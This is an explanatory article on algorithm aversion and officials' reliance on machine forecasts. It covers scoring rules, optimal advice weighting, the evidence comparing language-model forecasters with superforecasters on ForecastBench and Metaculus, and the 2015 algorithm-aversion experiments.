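# Algorithm aversion and officials' trust in machine-generated forecasts

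## What is a machine forecast, and how is trust in it measured?

Algorithm aversion is the habit of choosing a human forecast, or giving it more weight, when a machine forecast at least as accurate is available. The term dates from 2015, but psychologists raised the problem in the 1950s. They found that simple formulas predicted parole violations and college grades about as well as trained professionals did, or better, and that most professionals did not change how they made predictions. Automation bias is the opposite error of following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

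Both errors now matter to governments, because AI systems can estimate the probability of a coup or an epidemic within minutes, and somebody has to decide what to do with the estimate. The sensible goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a forecaster as much as its accuracy warrants and no more. Checking whether people achieve it requires measuring both the forecaster's accuracy and how far people follow its forecasts.

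### Formulas against experts

A machine forecast is a prediction made by a formula, a statistical model or an AI system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), count any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule as an algorithm, so even a checklist that assigns points qualifies.

One of the oldest machine forecasts was a simple tally. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each, such as the offence, the sentence and the parolee's age, and counted how many pointed towards success on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier test of a formula against human judgment in forecasting behaviour. Two prison psychiatrists were right slightly more often than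 the tally when they predicted success (85% and 80% of the time, against 76%), but less often when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). They also left some cases undecided, while the tally covered everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered such comparisons in a 1954 book. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of extracts from the book, includes his count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one is. The formula matched or beat the clinician in all but one, which Grove and Meehl later reclassified as a tie. Meehl gave several caveats in 1954. Almost all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and in some studies the researchers had tested the formula on the same cases they used to build it.

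Why should a formula do so well? Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave the answer that has lasted. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Regression, the standard method, picks the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes used the method to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students, from a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The fitted formula correlated .38 with the ratings on fresh data. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated .19. More surprisingly, a formula that gave all three items equal weight reached .48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale, so the exact gap deserves little faith.)

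Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. His best illustration is a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. Equal weights often suffice because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes said that fitting needs 15 or 20 cases per item of information before it is worthwhile.

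The largest summary is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than humans on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Grove and Meehl's earlier tally of the same studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the human. The claim that formulas beat experts therefore overstates the evidence, though formulas rarely do worse and are cheap. In most of the studies, the humans had all the formula's information and more.

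This record does not carry over automatically to the questions governments ask. A parole board sees thousands of similar cases with known outcomes, while a foreign ministry trying to predict whether a particular government will fall by June has a handful of loose precedents and information that nobody has tabulated. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the field as unfriendly to algorithms because the data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past cases belong together. Algorithms were used largely in a supporting role, for instance to combine the forecasts of many people.

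### What a language-model forecaster does

Language models partly removed that obstacle because they can read the news reports and government documents that a regression cannot use. A language-model forecaster combines such a model, usually a general-purpose one, with a program (the "scaffold") that runs it through a fixed series of research steps.

The routine starts with a precise question, including a deadline and a rule for deciding what counts as "yes". The model then writes search queries and reads the results, often splitting the work among several copies of itself. It then commonly produces several draft forecasts, which differ because a language model's output varies from run to run. The program combines the drafts into a single probability, for instance by taking the average or the median, and the model writes a rationale, the reasons that accompany the forecast.

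*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten from the summer of 2026, describes a machine forecast of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In two minutes, a system from the company FutureSearch started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources and a page of reasons. The reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project aiming to end them had a tight schedule, people may not bother with a daily nasal spray, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with a record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

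Agreement of that kind is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is accurate, and the outcome will not be known until 2040. Until then, an official has to judge the forecast mainly by the forecaster's record on other questions. Language-model forecasters are now close to the best humans on some kinds of question, but measuring any forecaster's record requires a scoring method.

### Keeping score

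A single probability is almost never right or wrong, because an event given a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30% occur.

However, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group and none of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but knows more about which days it will rain.

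The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, measures this difference. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the long run, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, and the more discriminating one scores 0.12.

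The squaring has a purpose. If the real chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score works out as

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so moving a forecast above or below *p* never improves the score on average. The other term is the uncertainty of the event itself, and it makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. A forecaster who is asked only about near-certain events will appear highly skilled, so fair comparisons put the same questions to everyone.

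### Two ways to measure reliance

Experimenters have mostly used two designs to find out how far people follow a machine forecast. They sound interchangeable and they are not.

In the choice design, participants decide whose forecasts will determine their pay. Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, asked people to predict how well business-school students had done, and to choose whether all ten of their own estimates or all ten of a statistical model's would count toward a bonus of up to $10. The money gives people a reason to pick the forecaster they believe is better, and it makes the cost of picking the worse one easy to calculate. But people who lose money by betting on themselves have not necessarily reasoned badly, since they may have seen no evidence about the model. The design also forces an all-or-nothing choice, whereas most real users of a forecast can combine it with their own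 opinion.

The advice design allows for that. A participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. Weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If an official puts the chance of a coup at 10%, sees a model's forecast of 40%, and moves to 16%, the weight is (16 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.2.

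If the coup happens, the official's first estimate scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, the model's forecast 0.36 and the final estimate about 0.71. The official gained something from the model but would have gained much more by adopting its forecast outright. If there is no coup, the first estimate scores 0.01, the final one about 0.03 and the model's forecast 0.16. One outcome therefore cannot settle whether 0.2 was the right weight. Under the expected-score formula, the move from 10% to 16% helps on average if the real chance was above 13%, the midpoint between the two, and the model beats the official's first estimate on average if the real chance was above 25%.

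People discount human advice too, so a low weight on a machine forecast does not by itself show algorithm aversion. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Across many experiments, the typical weight on advice is around 0.3. To isolate attitudes towards machines, experimenters have to give some participants the same advice labelled as human. Participants show algorithm aversion if they move further towards the advice when it is labelled as human, and algorithm appreciation if they move further when it is labelled as machine-generated.

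The same person can appear averse to algorithms in the choice design and appreciative of them in the advice design. Suppose someone gives a human adviser a weight of 0.3 and a model a weight of 0.4. In the advice design, this counts as algorithm appreciation because the model gets more weight than the human adviser. But a weight below 0.5 suggests that the person still trusts their own estimate more than the model's. When a bonus depends on choosing between the two, they may well choose their own, which counts as aversion in the choice design.

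Differences in how studies measure trust may explain a conflict in earlier findings. When people predicted from a list of facts, such as a student's grades and test scores, they preferred the algorithm until they received feedback on results, and human judgment afterwards. When they extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales, they preferred human judgment before feedback and the algorithm afterwards. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that the first group of studies had people choose between forecasts, while the second measured advice-taking, so the design could have produced the reversal. It therefore helps to check how a study measured preference before accepting a claim that people distrust algorithms or love them.

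### How much weight is right?

There is a benchmark for the advice design. Assume that the official's errors and the model's errors are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average, and independent, meaning that one's mistakes give no clue to the other's. Call the spread of the official's errors *s* and that of the model's errors *m*. (The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, and its square is the variance.) If the official gives the model a weight *w*, the variance of the final estimate is

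(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*m*².

The weight that makes this smallest is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²),

one's own error variance divided by the sum of the two. Equal accuracy gives 0.5, a plain average. With an error spread of 20 percentage points for the official and 10 for the model, the right weight is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8.

| Weight on the model | What the official does | Spread of the final error (points) |
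|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignores the model | 20 |
| 0.2 | moves a little, as in the coup example | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | averages the two | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | uses the best weight | 8.9 |
| 1 | adopts the model's forecast | 10 |

Even an official with twice the model's error adds something here, since 0.8 is better than adopting the model's forecast outright. But the advantage is small, and gaining it takes good judgment. An official who wrongly believes the two forecasts are equally good and averages them ends up with a larger error than the model alone.

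The best weight depends heavily on the assumption that the two errors are independent. An official and a language model that draw on the same newspapers will tend to make similar errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the spreads are still 20 and 10, the best weight on the model rises from 0.8 to exactly 1, so the official's own estimate adds nothing. An official who has information the model lacks, perhaps from a private conversation with a general, is much better placed to improve on the model's forecast.

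The formula is also hard to apply in practice. It suits quantities that can be looked up later, such as next year's inflation. For the probability of a single event, the error is the distance from the best probability anyone could have given, which nobody observes. Officials have to estimate the two spreads from long records on similar questions, and most have never kept a record of their own forecasts. The benchmark is most useful for catching large mistakes, such as giving a weight of only 0.2 to a forecaster with a much better record than one's own, and is too imprecise to distinguish a weight of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

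### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" to mean either an attitude or a behaviour. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, starts from the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of the other party. This is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the advice, delegating the decision or paying for the forecast. Like many experimenters, Irlenbusch also uses "trust in AI" for the behaviour, so a paper with "trust" in its title may have measured either one.

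How much officials use a system does not by itself show whether their reliance is well calibrated. Irlenbusch argues that their behaviour must be compared with evidence of how well the system performs, and adds that some refusals rest on principle, such as a view about who should make the decision. An official who rejects an accurate forecast for that reason has not misjudged its accuracy.

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) provides the best evidence in forecasting that people's attitudes towards advice can differ from how they use it. In two studies, participants forecast geopolitical events, were offered advice from different sources, and said which source they preferred. They clearly preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and when the second study added a hybrid of the two, they liked that best on every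 subject. These preferences made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. The revisions depended on how far the advice lay from their own first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

People underused the advice whatever its source. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), the registered plan for a follow-up study, reports that people in the earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice pooled many people's judgments and would have improved accuracy on average. Average weights can therefore be misleading, because they don't show how many people revised their forecasts. A mean of 0.3 could describe a group in which everybody moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or one in which most people don't move at all and a few adopt the advice completely. The two cases would need different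 remedies.

Preferences do matter earlier, when people choose whom to consult. In the two experiments in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants requested advice from a source of their choice before revising a geopolitical forecast. They tended to choose the hybrid adviser when it was available. But those who chose it revised their forecasts no differently from those who chose another source, and offering it did not make forecasts more accurate. When advice cost something, people asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask.

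None of these participants ran a ministry, and a null result in a few experiments does not prove that preferences never matter. Still, the findings count against the common shortcut of using officials' stated trust in an AI forecaster to predict its influence on them. A survey of stated trust may indicate whether officials will read the forecaster's report, but it is weak evidence of how much the report will change their judgments.

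## How accurate are language-model forecasters, including on AI itself?

An official who gives a machine forecast little weight makes a mistake only if the forecast deserves more. Forecasts now do deserve more on a large class of questions, those about well-defined events that will be settled within a few months. On these questions, the best language-model forecasters of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters and more accurate than most officials. There is much less evidence about their accuracy on what a policy would change or on events without precedent. Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low.

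### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which the institute generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the models cannot have seen the answers in their training data, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

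In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, but that does not show that there is none. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

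AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results by July. Doing well on those questions depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before, which suits a machine. The institute considered market questions a better test because they often call for judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

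The comparison is weak on the human side. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024 and have not competed since, so the AI systems have been answering different questions. The institute therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on later questions, which is slightly better (lower is better). But 57 questions is a small sample, and the uncertainty ranges of the two adjusted scores overlap almost entirely.

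The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

### People and bots on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Its FutureEval contests match ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, against the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus pools the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 99 shared questions from early 2026, on subjects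 such as petrol prices and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing.

For each question the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are those the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Converting the average score back into a ratio makes it easier to read. (On numeric questions the ratio compares probability densities.)

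| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | no |
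| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | no |

The spring score had a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Most of the narrowing came between mid-2025 and early 2026, and the further narrowing between spring and summer could easily be chance.

These scores are for a pooled team of leading bots, but an official is more likely to be using a single system. The top spring bot scored −4.51 by itself, and a pool of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Individual rankings also favour the professionals more than the team scores do. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

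Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, are similar. Astral Codex Ten reported that people took first and second place in spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville is a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and who has since worked with Preseen. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

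### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the July announcement the following week in *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise. The Metaculus contests largely answer this objection, because the professionals there forecast at the same time as the bots and could confer. Good Judgment had cited those contests in its own favour, saying the professionals had always led "by a large margin". That was fairly accurate for the seasons up to mid-2025, and Metaculus did not publish the much closer spring result until September.

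Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to answer. One "market question" asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is a matter of consulting climate data. Good Judgment's clients ask about novel geopolitical scenarios and emerging risks, on which data are sparse. The company has not found that language models equal its forecasters on this work, though it admits the sample is small. The Metaculus questions do not settle the matter either, because they all resolve within months.

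One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that, with enough evaluations, an AI system would eventually pass the human mark by chance. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August 2026, so a single narrow win is weak evidence of greater skill. The comparison also puts AI systems at a disadvantage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that the benchmark compares a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members.

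The most consequential objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated that repeating the displayed price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's 100-point scale, where answering 50% every time scores 50. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than that. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, each about five points more than copying the price would.

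The institute also ran its own simpler test models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with the price, worse than copying the price, and 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Those models lacked the search tools of the leading systems, and nobody has published the same comparison for the leading systems.

Copying alone cannot explain Cassi's result, however, because a copied price can at best equal the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Neither result is significant after correcting for the testing of all 527 entries, but the uncorrected p-values are reasonable to use because other people had singled out these two entries before Dominus tested them. The superforecasters also had the prices and mentioned them in some of their written reasons. When Dominus asked about the scoring,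 the institute replied that the latest market price is the right standard for the leading entries because they have tools and scaffolding.

For an official, copying matters most on questions that already have an active market. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions in which an AI system matched the market and often cited market-based trackers in its written reasons. Someone who reads both the market price and such a forecast is in effect reading the same forecast twice. AI forecasts add most where no market exists. The evidence that they do well there comes mainly from contests like Metaculus's, which hide the rival human forecasts from the bots, though the bots may sometimes find a related price elsewhere.

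### Forecasts of AI progress

The leading forecasters have done noticeably worse on AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checked version, that the equations for fluid flow can break down. This surprised OpenAI's own staff, who had set the model on all six open problems a week earlier. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

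Longer-range forecasts had been just as cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of 339 experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives further examples. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. By September, AI had scored 94%. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI reached that level in April.

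Todd attributes many of his own misses to a change of pace. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is usually sensible. Metaculus even tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly. That advice improves forecasts about elections and petrol prices, but it makes forecasts too low in a field where change is fast and continuing.

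Alexander mentions that some experts see no special failure here, and there is a good case for their view. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and people remember the surprises. Selection can also make sound forecasts look bad. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Averaging only over events that happened makes even well-calibrated forecasters look too low, because it leaves out the advances that people rightly thought unlikely. The gap between the two groups is more informative, since they answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 near-term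 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and pandemics.

The misses are also not independent. If five unrelated events each have a 5% chance, three or more of them will happen about once in 860 tries. If a single cause, such as faster progress in general, makes all five happen together or not at all, three or more will happen once in 20 tries. The many surprises from 2025 and 2026 may therefore amount to one or two large ones.

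Earlier and broader forecasts have fared better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the predictions about right overall. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that people known for forecasting AI well have a much better record on technical capabilities than on politics, the economy or culture.

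On balance, the evidence supports raising forecasts of near-term AI capabilities somewhat, especially where a measured trend is ahead of the forecast. It does not equally support raising forecasts of AI's effects on society. Most of the resolved examples are forecasts made by humans. Alexander says AI forecasters have also predicted too low, but they have a much shorter record on such questions.

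### What a track record says about rare events

Governments care a great deal about events that are unlikely in any given year, such as a severe pandemic. For such events, the right decision can depend on whether the probability is 2% or 5%. A precaution that costs $3 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss pays for itself on average when the probability is above 3%.

This difference barely changes an average Brier score. Suppose the true chance is 5% on every question in a set. A forecaster who always says 2% will do worse on average than one who always says 5% by (0.02 − 0.05)², or 0.0009. That is about a fifth of the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions, which is itself too small to distinguish from chance. If only one question in ten is about a rare event, the effect on the average score is a tenth as large.

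Metaculus's logarithmic score is more sensitive, but a single surprise can change the result. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance scores 92 points lower than one who gave it 5%. Over 99 questions, that difference lowers the forecaster's average by 0.9 points, most of the gap between bots and professionals in spring 2026.

It takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster who gives each event a 2% chance or one who gives it 5% is right. With 100 questions, the first expects two events and the second expects five, but if 5% is correct, there is still a 12% chance of seeing two or fewer. With about 200 questions, a test can have a 5% chance of rejecting the 2% forecast if it is correct and an 80% chance of rejecting it if 5% is correct. Limiting both false rejections and missed ones to roughly 5% takes about 400 questions.

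Those questions also have to be independent. There can be enough questions about coups, since yearly forecasts for 40 fragile states give 200 in five years, although coups in neighbouring countries may be linked. A question that resolves once a year, such as whether a severe pandemic will begin, would take 200 years to reach that number.

ForecastBench does have many long shots. Some AI entries have answered about 3,000 market questions, and half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Such a record could show whether a system's 2% forecasts come true about 2% of the time on everyday questions, but not whether its forecasts are as reliable for an event that has never happened. The system would have no similar cases to reason from, and its errors on everyday questions may have quite different causes. For example, the Millennium Problem event happened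 after a 5% forecast, which counts against the forecast, but one outcome is not enough to tell whether the right figure was 10% or 60%.

### When to discount

On ordinary questions that resolve within months, an official has little reason to discount a machine forecaster with a proven record. If the machine is more accurate than the official, its forecast should get more than half the weight, unless the official has information that the machine lacks. The record has to belong to the system in use, because systems differ so much. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, while one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

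Discounting AI forecasts is better justified for conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year ago and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought in November 2026 that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, and a new benchmark is in preparation. Even an accurate answer can mislead an official who wants to know what a policy would do. For example, governments tend to send peacekeepers where violence is already rising, so the chance of violence given a deployment may be high even if the deployment reduces it.

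Officials who discount a machine forecast about AI capabilities can be adjusting it in the wrong direction. Suppose an official privately puts the chance of an advance at 1%, sees a machine forecast of 5% and moves only to 2%. The past errors suggest that even 5% may be too low.

Machine forecasts of rare events lack a track record, so officials have reason to treat them as rough. But officials' own lower estimates are also untested, so the missing record is no reason to fall back on them. It helps to ask first whether the decision would change anywhere in the plausible range. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% chance, nobody needs to settle whether the true chance is 2% or 5%.

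## Do people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it err?

An official who uses a forecasting model for long enough will see it err, even if the model is excellent. In experiments published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. The effect is smaller than its reputation suggests, changing the choice of about one person in seven in the largest experiment. Later studies found it only under some conditions. Part of the effect seems to be a reasonable response, given people's mistaken beliefs about how often a good model errs.

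### The 2015 experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with two tasks. In the first, participants played a business-school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted that person's percentile among classmates on a combined measure of grades, classmates' respect and career success. In the second, participants used five facts about a US state, including its number of major airports and its population rank, to predict where it ranked, from 1 to 50, by the number of airline passengers who departed from it in 2011. The researchers built a statistical model for each task from the same kinds of facts.

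Most of the experiments began by randomly assigning participants to four groups for a practice stage. One group watched the model's forecasts, one made its own, one did both, and a control group did neither. Participants learned the right answer after each of the 15 practice forecasts (10 in the airline task). They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. In the business-school task, the choice covered ten forecasts, and each one within five percentiles of the truth usually earned $1. In the airline task, it covered one forecast, worth $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

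| Study | Task | Participants | Model's average error | Humans' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | business school | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | business school | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | airline | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | airline | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | business school | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

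The errors in the table come from the paid forecasts only. With the practice forecasts included, humans produced 15% to 29% more error than the model in the business-school task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task.

In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters, and the payment rule varied. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more people. In Study 4, each participant was matched with someone from Study 1 and chose between that person's forecasts and the model's. Studies 1, 2 and 4 took place in a university laboratory, mostly with people in their early twenties. Participants in Studies 3a and 3b were older and came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

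The business-school model forecast better than the participants did, but it was still not very accurate. If students are spread evenly across the percentiles, answering "50" every time gives an average error of about 25 percentile points. The model did only slightly better than that, and the participants did slightly worse. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. Anyone who watched the model for 15 rounds saw it miss repeatedly.

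In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen both forecasters, although 83% of them had seen the model forecast better. That share was about two thirds in Studies 1 and 4 and at least nine tenths in the airline studies. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

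*Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from Study 3b, confirms the published results and gives the counts.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| neither forecaster | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| only their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| only the model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing the model err accounts for this 14-point difference. "Abandon" is therefore a strong word, because many people still chose the model after seeing its mistakes, and 43% of those who had not seen any bet against it anyway.

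The evidence from Study 3a is weaker. People who had seen both forecasters perform chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform (p = 0.03), but the difference was not significant when only those who had seen the model do better were counted (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues disclosed that their earlier, similar studies had also given weaker results, so they ran Study 3b with two and a half times as many people, and the effect held in both comparisons.

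Two secondary results are relevant to officials. In Study 2, fewer people chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the dollar. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger in Study 4 than over themselves in Study 1, which suggests that aversion may be stronger among people whose own work the model would replace.

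### What happened to confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.0 to 3.2 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in every experiment that tested this. Seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call this pattern "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it as one of several causes of algorithm aversion, along with a desire for agency and ignorance about why algorithms perform well.

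Lost confidence explains only part of the change in behaviour. In the business-school task, participants who lost confidence in the model ended up about equally confident in the two forecasters, and most then chose the human. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters still had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.4 against 2.9), but 58% bet on themselves. Most participants seem to have treated their own judgment as the default and wanted the model to be clearly better before switching.

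### Expecting perfection

People may abandon a model after seeing it err because they expected it to make fewer errors. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but participants actually got about two. People who had watched ten of the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 or 16 exactly right, which was far below the control group's estimate but still much too high.

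In every group, people thought the model more likely than a human to produce a perfect forecast. This contradicts a simple version of this explanation, that people choose a human because they think only a human could be perfect. Even among participants in Study 3b who thought the model more likely to be perfect, seeing it perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%.

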